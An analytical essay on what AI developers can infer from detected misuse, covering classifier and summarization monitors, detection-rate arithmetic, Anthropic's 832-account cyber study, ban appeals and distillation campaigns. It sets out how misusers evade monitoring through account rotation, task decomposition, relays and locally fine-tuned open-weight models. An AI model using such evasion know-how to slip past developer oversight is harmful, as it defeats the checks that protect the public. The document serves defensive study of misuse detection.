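# Learning About AI Misuse from Deployment When Skilled Users Hide It

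## What developers learn from deployment, and why hidden misuse matters

Developers learn about some of the dangers of their AI models only after release. Before release, staff and outside experts test what a model can do and how it behaves. The public then uses it for purposes the testers may never have considered. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch part of that use, block some of it and repair its safeguards. Deployment feedback is what the developer learns this way about a model's risks and safeguards. A capable malicious user has good reason to hide misuse from the developer. If the developer's records show few serious cases, either few occurred or the developer missed them, and it cannot tell which from the records alone.

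### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

Developers need to learn from deployment partly because testing before release is limited. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, scores on standard tests do not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model will fail. In one of its examples, models with strong test scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real medical interactions. The users in that example meant no harm. The gap between test results and real-world behaviour is probably wider for misuse, because testers can only guess what people will want to do with a model.

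OpenAI traces its practice to GPT-2, a language model of 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) which continued a text by predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. In February 2019 the company therefore withheld the full model and published a much smaller one. By May it was calling this plan staged release, which meant publishing a family of models gradually and evaluating the effects after each stage. It released two intermediate sizes, in May and August, and the full model in November.

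OpenAI listed evidence of use in the wild and "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses" among its grounds for the May release. It had to infer some uses because anyone could download the published versions and run them privately, so it saw little beyond what users showed in public and what its research partners reported. In August, OpenAI wrote that malicious use of the version then available could still change its plans for the largest one. In November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but conceded that it "cannot be aware of all threats". The same announcement described work by terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, who had fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on chosen texts) to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI therefore knew that misuse was possible but had no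 strong evidence that it had happened, and it could not tell how much of any misuse it would have noticed.

OpenAI got a better view of misuse in June 2020, when it began to offer its models through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the company's own computers. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what OpenAI learned over the next two years. The company had built its defences around misleading political content and malware, but the hundreds of actors it stopped (people or groups behind misuse, each of whom may hold many accounts) had a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's answers early on, because it was concerned about long misleading articles. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on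 violations, and the company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

That is a good example of experience correcting a guess, but the experience came from misuse that OpenAI had caught. In the same post, the company asked what kinds of incident it might still be missing.

How well lessons from deployment apply to later systems depends on how AI progresses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes two possibilities. If powerful AI arrives in one sudden jump, developers can learn little about it from today's systems, and it makes sense to treat those systems with outsized caution as practice. If it arrives as a series of steadily more useful systems, each one is the best available source of lessons for the next. OpenAI holds the second view and calls its policy iterative deployment, though it grants that insights from earlier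 models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, restated the policy in *Our principles*. He wrote that the worry about releasing GPT-2 was misplaced in retrospect but led the company to iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out".

Altman may well be right about GPT-2, a model that sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, but his verdict draws on seven years of hindsight. The record in November 2019 could not have supported it. Mistakes can also do more harm now. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. Learning about misuse by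 watching it happen is acceptable for medical spam, but it is much harder to defend for attacks of this kind unless the developer can count on seeing them early.

### The working cycle

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the steps its team follows to investigate and respond to misuse of the company's model, Claude: detect, investigate, attribute, ban, strengthen the safeguards, and share relevant findings with governments and other companies.

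Detection relies first on classifiers, automated systems that label requests or answers as allowed or harmful. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several running at once, each checking for one type of harm while the conversation continues. Each classifier judges a single exchange, but some misuse is visible only across many. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. In the paper's method, a model summarizes each exchange, then reads up to hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report rates the possible harm, and that rating determines whether a human reviews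 it. The method also found attempts to buy precursors for explosives, which nobody had put on the list of harms to look for.

Some cases get past all of this, so analysts also search for misuse themselves. They compare unusual spikes in an account's activity with normal use, check outside reports against the company's own data, and watch forums where malicious actors talk. Anthropic has described this work as a safety net for harms that its large-scale detection misses.

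An alarm is only a reason to investigate. In the monitoring that Sumers and colleagues describe, a reviewer who found a report suspicious then read the exchanges it cited and a random sample of prompts. Investigators may also look for evidence outside the service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a case the company named "High Five", in which ChatGPT accounts produced large numbers of short comments on Philippine politics. Investigators found the comments on TikTok and Facebook, and the TikTok comments clustered around five channels that promoted the country's president.

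The next step is attribution, which means trying to establish who is responsible. OpenAI connected High Five to a marketing company in the Philippines, but often the evidence does not identify anyone by name. In another case from the same report, about fraudulent applications for remote jobs, OpenAI could not determine the people's locations or nationalities, only that their behaviour matched schemes publicly linked to North Korea. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) suggests that attribution is getting harder. Technical sophistication used to be a clue to who was behind an operation, but the company no longer considers it reliable, since individuals with AI now sustain campaigns that would recently have required many skilled people. Some attackers also do not use their own accounts. One worked for roughly three weeks with a stolen API key, the credential that ties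 requests to a customer.

The developer then bans the accounts. This cuts off the actor's access, but the developer also loses sight of what the actor does next, because it happens somewhere else or under another name. After OpenAI banned the first High Five accounts, technical and behavioural signs led it to believe that the same actor had tried several times to come back.

Finally, developers use the findings to build new safeguards. After studying accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors. Developers base these safeguards on the misuse they have detected, so methods that have never been detected don't inform them.

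### What an alarm is worth

Three quantities determine how much a developer can infer from its alarms. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of misuse that the system detects. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate use that it flags. The base rate is the share of users, or of requests, that is malicious.

Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 100 are malicious, a base rate of 0.001%. A detector catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Both figures sound excellent. The detector finds 90 malicious users, and it also flags 0.1% of 9,999,900 legitimate ones, which is about 10,000 people:

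90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Perfect detection would hardly help, since it would add only ten true alarms. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would leave about 1,000 false alarms and raise the share of real alarms to roughly 8%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one legitimate user in 110,000.

OpenAI faced a version of this problem in 2019, when it tried to detect text written by GPT-2. In August, it estimated that a deployed detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s.

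False alarms take up investigators' time, and some get innocent people banned; Anthropic overturned about 1,500 bans on appeal in the second half of 2024. A developer therefore has strong reasons to make its detector less sensitive. But a less sensitive detector misses the cases that look most like legitimate use, which are the cases a skilled actor tries to produce. The 90% in the example is an average. It would be the same whether the ten missed users were a random tenth of the group or its ten most capable members, though in the second case the detection rate for capable actors would be zero.

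### Three uses of the record

Estimating how much misuse there is requires the most from detection. A developer that has confirmed 90 malicious users can divide by the detection rate to get the total, which is 100 if the rate is 90% but 1,000 if it is 9%. The developer therefore needs to know the detection rate for the kind of actor it is worried about. Even to claim that misuse fell since last year, it has to assume that the detection rate did not fall too.

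The total amount of misuse matters much less for improving safeguards, because one confirmed case of a trick that works is reason enough to close the gap. The developer still assumes that the misuse it has caught resembles the misuse it has missed, because a classifier built from detected cases protects against undetected ones only to the extent that they use similar methods.

Warning of new dangers requires the least from detection, because a single confirmed case proves that something can happen. Anthropic accordingly chooses the most notable and novel cases for its threat reports, and says that it does not present them as typical misuse. This works only if somebody recognises the danger and the system has a fair chance of catching at least one instance early. That chance can be small. If five actors independently attempt a new kind of attack, and each has a 10% chance of being detected,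 the probability that the developer sees none of them is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. A company that cites the absence of observed misuse in favour of a release may therefore have missed misuse that occurred.

### Three ways of hiding

Account rotation means spreading activity over many accounts or replacing banned accounts with new ones. It removes the link between accounts, so one persistent actor appears in the record as several minor actors or a series of new ones.

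Decomposition hides the purpose of a harmful task by splitting it into requests that each look legitimate and combining the answers elsewhere. Developers have begun to build defenses against it. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic now offers a tool that looks for misuse spread across many requests, for business customers whose conversations the company does not retain.

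In local fine-tuning, an actor takes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement, and trains it further to weaken or remove its safeguards. The actor then uses the model on a private machine, so no request reaches the developer and the developer has no record of the misuse.

Each of these makes a different number in the example unreliable. With rotation, the 100 malicious "users" are 100 accounts held by some smaller, unknown number of people. Decomposition lowers the 90%, mainly for actors with the skill to plan the split. Misuse on a local model happens outside the activity of the 10 million users, so no improvement to the detector would find it. An actor can also move between channels during a project. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model, and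 adds that such actors may use different models at different points in their work. The company behind any one of those models may then have a record of only one stage of the operation, perhaps one that looks harmless.

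## What a record of detected misuse can and cannot show

A developer's record of misuse contains only the cases it detected. For any one kind of misuse, the record relates to the actual number of cases like this:

detected cases = actual cases × detection rate for that kind

No single detection rate applies to all misuse. Anthropic's separate classifiers for different types of harm probably do not work equally well, and careful actors are harder to detect than careless ones.

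Suppose 1,000 crude scammers and 100 skilled intruders use a service over six months, and the developer detects 50% of the scammers and 5% of the intruders. Its record holds 500 scammers and 5 intruders, so intruders make up 1% of the detected cases but 9% of the actual ones. In the next six months everyone behaves as before, but a better detector raises the detection rate for intruders to 10%. The developer now finds ten intruders, and a reader of its figures could easily conclude that skilled intrusion had doubled. A real increase can also go unnoticed. If the number of intruders doubles to 200 while their detection rate halves to 2.5%, the developer still finds five.

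This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because detected cases differ systematically from undetected ones. For example, in August 2025 Anthropic described one method for finding child sexual abuse material, which was to compare uploads with a database of known images (Anthropic, 2025). It later added a classifier for images that nobody had catalogued. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for these cases, and 2,018 of them came from the new classifier (Anthropic, 2026). Users may well have uploaded similar images a year earlier, but the old method could not have found them.

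People who study data breaches have faced this problem for years. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, 48% of which involved ransomware. In an appendix, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to take this as a 48% chance of a ransomware attack, because the figure describes only organisations that "got breached AND detected it AND reported it". The large sample keeps random error in the breach figures to at most 0.9 percentage points, by Verizon's estimate, but it doesn't correct for breaches that nobody noticed.

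### The 832 accounts

Anthropic has published one record of detected misuse in enough detail to examine closely. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's threat investigators found the accounts. The analysis includes only banned accounts with enough detail to identify the actor's techniques.

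An account therefore entered the study only if Anthropic noticed it, investigated it, banned it and knew enough about it. The last condition probably favours actors who did a lot of work in one account over those who spread their work across several or whom Anthropic stopped within hours.

The study summarized each account's activity and extracted the techniques described in the summary. It then matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into tactics (aims, such as getting into a network) and techniques (ways of achieving them). This produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

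They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- Up to 35 points depend on the actor: how clear the malicious intent was, how skilled the actor seemed, what other intelligence indicated, and whether the actor tried to evade detection. Claude graded technical skill from the actor's prompts and use of tools.
- Up to 35 points depend on how far the model could help with the requested harm and on the interface, with coding agents and direct programming access scoring highest.
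- Up to 30 points depend on actual or potential consequences, which the authors judged from the safety classifiers' scores and investigators' assessments.

Guru and colleagues add these parts instead of multiplying them, so a missing part does not reduce the score to zero. Someone who builds working malware but has no known victim can still score highly. The score measures how concerning a case is. Guru and colleagues state that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

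Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Of all the accounts, 560 (67%) used it to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The study does not establish that attackers in general use AI mainly for preparation. It contains about ten malware accounts for every lateral-movement account (the groups overlap). If Anthropic was five times as likely to catch and document a malware account as a lateral-movement account, the actual ratio was about two to one. The ratio could also be higher than ten to one, since commands aimed at somebody else's network may be easier to recognise as an attack than a request for code. Guru and colleagues found relatively few attacks on cloud infrastructure and on the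 directory systems that manage company accounts, although both are common targets in real-world attacks. Attackers may seldom want help with these, or their requests may look so much like routine administration that nobody notices them.

Anthropic matched everything to a catalogue of known techniques, so an entirely new one had no category to go into, as Verizon acknowledges. Guru and colleagues likewise note that the catalogue has no entry for the behaviour of the most dangerous actors, such as having an AI agent run the stages of an attack without human intervention. Verizon analysed an earlier version of the data, with 793 actors, and counted how many known malicious programs already used each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known program or none. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect so far is to automate and scale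 up methods that defenders already know how to detect. That may be right, but the catalogue has no place for new methods, and investigators are presumably better at spotting ones they have seen before.

### Did attackers become more dangerous?

The study's most striking result is that the share of accounts with a score of medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that more actors are using AI for cyber operations and that their actions carry higher risk.

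The gap is too large to be chance, provided the accounts divided roughly evenly between the two periods. A change in detection is a more serious possibility. To see how big a change it would take, it helps to use odds, which here means the number of higher-risk accounts for each low-risk one:

first half: 33.5 / 66.5 ≈ 0.50

second half: 56.1 / 43.9 ≈ 1.28

change: 1.28 / 0.50 ≈ 2.5

The odds in the study equal the actual odds multiplied by the relative detection rate, which is the detection rate for higher-risk accounts divided by the rate for low-risk accounts. If the actual mix of attackers stayed the same, the relative detection rate must have risen by a factor of about 2.5. Detection here means passing every filter for inclusion in the study, including whether investigators had enough detail.

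Several smaller changes could combine to produce a change as large as 2.5-fold. Suppose Anthropic became 27% better at finding higher-risk accounts, while busy investigators documented minor cases only half as often as before. Together, these effects would give 1.27 × 2, or about 2.5. If attackers' behaviour also changed, detection would need to change less. A 60% rise in the actual odds and a 60% rise in the relative detection rate would together produce the same result. The real change could also be larger than 2.5-fold if higher-risk actors became harder to detect compared with the rest.

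The authors accept that "improved threat detection techniques may have contributed to this increase", but they also give evidence that behaviour changed. In the second half of the year, they saw more requests for help with work inside networks the attacker had already entered, some from actors with low or moderate skill. Account discovery (finding which user accounts exist on a compromised system) rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%. Phishing fell by 8.6% and attack tool development by 12%.

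This evidence has some weight, because these proportions would not have changed if Anthropic had only become better at finding every kind of attacker equally. But better detection of activity inside networks would produce exactly this pattern. The technique counts cannot rule out that explanation, because they come from the same 832 accounts as the risk scores.

The changes in technique are also modest. Guru and colleagues call them a "subtle directional shift" and report that the most common techniques and their frequency changed little over the year. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Yet the odds of a higher risk score rose 2.5 times, which is odd given how little attackers' methods changed, and the scoring may be part of the reason. Points for clear intent and points from the classifiers both depend on how much Anthropic could see, so better classifiers or fuller summaries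 could move an account from low to medium risk without any change in what its owner did. Verizon also lists the number of detection hits among the signals behind the rating. Greater use of coding agents would add points too, but there was no statistically distinguishable difference in risk between users of different interfaces, so this probably explains little of the rise.

"Medium risk or higher" also sounds more alarming than it is. In the version of the data that Verizon used, fewer than 1% of the actors were rated high or critical, so the rise consists almost entirely of accounts moving from low to medium. A rising share doesn't show that the number of attackers is growing, since a share can rise while the total falls.

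Anthropic could learn more by running its current detectors and scoring method over whatever activity it still has from the first half of the period. This would hold detection constant, making changes in behaviour easier to see. Without that test, the most reasonable reading is that attackers did move somewhat towards work inside networks, but that the rise from 33.5% to 56.1% is a poor measure of how much.

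### Skill at hacking and skill at hiding

Guru and colleagues found that technical skill was a weak guide to risk. Because skill was part of the risk score, they removed it and measured its correlation with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect positive one. Statistically, differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), adds that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The company's explanation is that AI now does highly technical work for the actor.

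That is plausible, but the correlation between skill and risk could also look weak because the sample includes only actors who were caught. If most actors who are both highly skilled and highly dangerous escape detection, the sample will understate the correlation. It could instead overstate the correlation if Anthropic notices skilled actors only when they do something flagrant, because the skilled actors in its sample would then be unusually high-risk. Nobody can tell which distortion is larger without knowing the detection rates.

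Besides, Claude graded skill at cyberattacks, and someone who is good at breaking into computers can still be bad at hiding it. In September 2026, Anthropic described a French-speaking criminal who ran an automated system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and other credentials. The same person left a server's address and several of their own credentials exposed.

Anthropic writes in the biological misuse section of its September report that overt malicious intent is "often evidence that a particular actor is not all that sophisticated", because such an actor is not hiding their purpose. More sophisticated actors can present their work as ordinary science, which is easy in biology because the same information can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. Some researchers may not know the purpose of their work. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat,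 employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

If Anthropic is right about this, the June study underrepresents capable actors and underrates their risk. Actors who conceal malicious intent are less likely to enter the record, and those who do enter it get lower risk scores because they receive fewer points for clear intent. The score does include points for trying to evade detection, but investigators can award them only for attempts they notice.

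Developers do catch some skilled users. The September report also describes a group whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries and defence companies, and used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic found this group, so the detection rate for capable actors is above zero, but the case does not show how far above.

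### From bans to published cases

Threat reports add another round of selection, because Anthropic publishes only its most notable and novel cases. Proportions among published cases therefore depend on editorial choices as well as on detection. The September report includes six cases of conventional weapons work, three from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen, but these counts do not show that half of all such misuse comes from China. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia, so users there have to get around its regional controls. This gives the company an extra chance to notice them, which it would not have with an engineer doing the same work in a country where Claude is available.

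The cases were also discovered in different ways. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an outside investigative project. Without the tip, the operation might have stayed hidden. In a biological case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry. Investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude.

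In two further cases, involving venoms and toxins, the biological classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, but these researchers were studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. The company banned the accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions. A table of bans by official reason would list them as regional violations and leave them out of the count for biology. Even a full investigation did not establish what these scientists intended. Anthropic does not assert that any of the researchers in its biological cases intended harm.

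The same report describes a search of 30 days of activity that Anthropic associated with adversarial state institutions. The search found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. A reader who knew only the report's five biological case studies would probably have expected worse. Because the search covered a defined group over a defined period, it is a better guide to proportions within that group than the case studies are, but it does not cover researchers whose affiliation Anthropic failed to recognise.

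### Wrongful bans

Not every banned account belonged to someone who had misused the service. Anthropic publishes half-yearly figures on bans and appeals. Anthropic (2025) covers the second half of 2024 and Anthropic (2026) the second half of 2025, and the company's other updates fill in the rest:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
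| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic later overturned 42,000, or 0.37%, of the 11.4 million bans it issued in the first half of 2026, judging them mistaken. The false positive rate is a different measure, the share of legitimate users who were banned, and the table does not include the number of legitimate users needed to calculate it.

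The 0.37% figure is unreliable even as an estimate of the share of bans that were mistaken, because the number of appeals was only about 3.5% of the number of bans. An innocent person with a free account may open another one or switch to a competitor, and a guilty person may appeal on the chance that it succeeds. The published figures are compatible with 42,000 mistakes, if every innocent person appealed and the reviewers always decided correctly. They are also compatible with about 1.2 million, or 10.6% of all bans, if the people who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did.

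Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Investigators learn the truth about a case only when someone chooses to have it investigated, and here the banned users largely make that choice by deciding whether to appeal.

The totals are also a poor measure of misuse because they include other kinds of violation. In August 2025, Anthropic listed breaches of its usage policy as the ground for enforcement, and by January 2026 it had added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. The almost eightfold rise in bans between the last two periods in the table does not show that misuse rose as much. Anthropic also bans networks that open fraudulent accounts by the thousand, so a few organisations can greatly increase the total. The labels in the 832-account study are probably more reliable than those for the average ban, because the accounts were chosen for their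 detailed evidence of malicious activity.

### Conclusions that do not need the detection rate

One confirmed case is enough to show that a kind of misuse exists. In the June study, the account that scored 100, the highest possible score, belonged to a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. In the campaign, Claude explored victims' networks, exploited weaknesses and collected data with little human direction, while people set the strategy and controlled the final removal of the data.

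A record can also show how an actor carried out the misuse. The espionage campaign used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. Guru and colleagues found that the campaign's distinguishing feature was the software its operators had built around Claude, which let the model link the stages of an attack by itself. Anthropic is now developing ways to detect such patterns.

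A developer's account of how people misused its model covers only what the developer could see. Anthropic found a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic learned of an apparently failed test firing because the group came back within hours to work out what had gone wrong, but the company could see little of the wider weapons programme.

Finally, a record gives a minimum count. At least 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement in the year to March 2026, minus any that Anthropic misjudged. The true number could be 60 or 6,000, and narrowing that range requires evidence from outside the record. The 54 accounts may also belong to far fewer actors.

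## Account rotation: from counting accounts to identifying actors

Developers count accounts because they can see and ban them, but an account is only a set of login details. Rotation makes one actor look like many users. A reseller's single account may carry requests from dozens of strangers, and when a thief uses a customer's key, the misuse appears under the customer's name. The 54 lateral-movement accounts could therefore belong to fewer or more than 54 actors.

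### Where the accounts come from

Opening an account no longer takes much human work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes software that registers accounts automatically and gets past the puzzles and text-message codes meant to stop it. One group linked to China tried a public script that registered premium accounts and immediately cancelled them. Google believes such automation gives attackers large-scale access to the best models and protects their work from account bans.

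Another China-linked group, which has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used relay software to pool Google, Anthropic and OpenAI accounts. A relay accepts requests from several people and passes each one to an available account, so one person's requests may be spread across several accounts and mixed with other people's. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that such tools can hide individual traffic patterns from safety monitoring.

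Some businesses sell this as a service. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to American models, including Claude and ChatGPT, which their makers do not allow in China. Such resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward each customer's request through accounts registered abroad. Customers may not know which model they are using. In February 2026, Google described underground services that criminals market as independent models but that run on commercial ones.

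Stolen keys create a different problem, because the account is genuine and its owner has done nothing wrong. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, use it to get computing at somebody else's expense, and hide behind it. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. The campaign reached the internal systems of at least 14 of its 42 targets. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked companies with their own keys, switching to a victim's keys automatically after stealing them. In both cases, the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers and did not break into Anthropic itself.

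The trade in AI accounts seems to be growing. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports Google's September finding that average underground prices for these accounts had more than doubled during the year. Google links this to rising demand, though a shortage of stolen accounts would also push prices up. Mitchell also describes an attacker who entered a company's cloud environment and switched on AI services there. This method works even when the company has no AI key to steal.

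Owners do have a reason to notice heavy use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMjacking* (November 2026) describes how attackers hijack companies' paid access to models, leaving victims with hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), the charges reached $1 million at some organisations. An attacker who needs only fifty answers adds almost nothing to the bill, so the owner is much less likely to report the theft.

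### The distillation campaigns

The largest known examples of account rotation come from companies that wanted to copy a model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distil their own models. Illicit distillation is covert and unauthorised, and it requires a huge number of outputs, which gives a company a reason to seek out networks of fraudulent accounts. A company in China has a second reason, because Anthropic bans use there.

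Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three Chinese AI companies. Counting each banned account as a separate offender would give about 24,000 offenders, but Anthropic believes there were three. One proxy network (a service that passes customers' requests through its own accounts) managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

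By September, Anthropic had found campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributed the largest to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in Alibaba's first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Counting each ban as an offender removed would therefore overstate what the bans achieved, because one company was behind all the accounts and it was still using Claude.

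Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several organisations often use the same proxy networks. So a pool of accounts may not belong to one actor either.

Moonshot's network of 5,380 accounts also carried requests from the company's own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 such requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers, while they believed they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. One customer, whom Anthropic assessed as probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance-camera data about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The proxy network held the account and Moonshot sent the request, so anyone who classified these accounts only as distillation would have missed the customer's surveillance.

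Anthropic's figures also give a rough idea of how busy each account was:

| Campaign | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | peak day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 |
| Zhipu (reasoning extraction) | 10 days | 273 | 770,609 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 13 |
| Moonshot (forwarded requests) | 10 days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 |

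The averages are calculated as if every account was active throughout, so accounts that lasted only a few days must have been busier. Even so, a daily limit low enough to stop Alibaba's accounts would probably have missed most of Moonshot's, since many ordinary people send six requests a day.

Anthropic competes with the companies it names, and outsiders cannot check each attribution from the conclusions and totals it has published. But other developers have described the same kind of activity. Google described campaigns against its own models that exceeded 100 million prompts, according to Mitchell and Cybersecurity Dive. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. These reports make the general pattern credible, but they do not confirm the number of accounts or exchanges that Anthropic attributes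 to each company.

### What rotation changes

Suppose an actor needs 90 days of access to finish a project, and a developer's monitor has a 2% chance of catching any active malicious account on any given day. The actor could use one account for 90 days, three accounts for 30 days each, or a new account every day. The chance that the monitor catches at least one of them is the same each time:

1 − 0.98^90 ≈ 84%

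Account rotation changes how much the developer learns from catching the actor and how much the actor loses. It doesn't help the actor avoid being caught at least once.

If the actor keeps one account and the monitor catches it within the 90 days, it does so on day 33 on average. The developer can then read a month of work, see where it was heading and close the account before the actor finishes the project. If the actor opens a new account every day, the monitor catches 1.8 accounts on average over the whole project. The actor loses a day or two of work and carries on, and the developer's records show the three-month project as one or two minor users who were each active for a day.

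This calculation is optimistic for the developer because it assumes that the monitor evaluates each day's activity separately. Some of the best monitors, such as Anthropic's method of summarizing many exchanges together, depend on a pattern building up in one user's activity.

Short-lived accounts can keep such a monitor from gathering enough evidence to identify a malicious user. Take the earlier base rate of one malicious user in 100,000, and suppose that a malicious user is twice as likely as a legitimate one to produce each day's activity. The odds that the user is malicious then double each day. After 17 days they have grown by a factor of 2^17, or about 131,000, which makes the user more likely malicious than not. If the actor changes accounts every five days, the odds for each account grow by a factor of only 32, which leaves roughly one malicious user for every 3,000 legitimate ones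 who look the same. The actor could work for years without any account becoming suspicious enough to investigate.

Linkage means inferring that several accounts belong to one actor, so that their evidence can be combined. Four linked accounts of five days each contain 20 days of evidence. If the days were independent, that would raise the odds that the actor is malicious to about ten to one. Real evidence grows more slowly because the days are not independent. A legitimate security tester may do the same suspicious-looking work every day of the week, and after five days an investigator knows little more than after one.

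### How developers link accounts

Computer scientists studied fake identities long before AI developers faced them. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), named after a book about a woman with multiple personalities, John Douceur of Microsoft Research described the problem in networks of computers that cooperate without a central manager. Such a network might keep copies of a file on several machines in case one fails, but this fails to protect the file if an attacker's single machine is posing as all of them.

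One defence is to make every participant prove that it has some resource, such as the computing power to solve a puzzle in time. Douceur showed that an attacker with as much of the resource as 100 of the weakest legitimate participants can still pass as 100 of them. If the network runs its tests at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resource to pass as any number of participants. Douceur concluded that, under realistic conditions, a network can't prevent the attack without a central authority to vouch for identities.

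An AI developer is a central authority, so it can do better. But many sign-up checks are tests of resources, which show that somebody controls an email address, a phone number or a payment card. An actor who can get 5,000 of each can open 5,000 accounts, and if the same phone number can verify a new account every week, it doesn't limit how many accounts an actor can open. Identity checks are harder to pass in bulk, and Anthropic now requires them from some suspicious users, but they don't stop someone using a stolen key, because the customer it belongs to has already passed any checks.

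Developers therefore also look for connections between accounts after sign-up. The most obvious are technical, such as shared internet addresses or servers. In 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that used infrastructure related to two known Chinese hacking groups. Some of the accounts researched topics such as American military communications, while others on the same networks configured servers and developed software. The shared networks were good evidence of a connection, but they could not show how many people or teams were involved.

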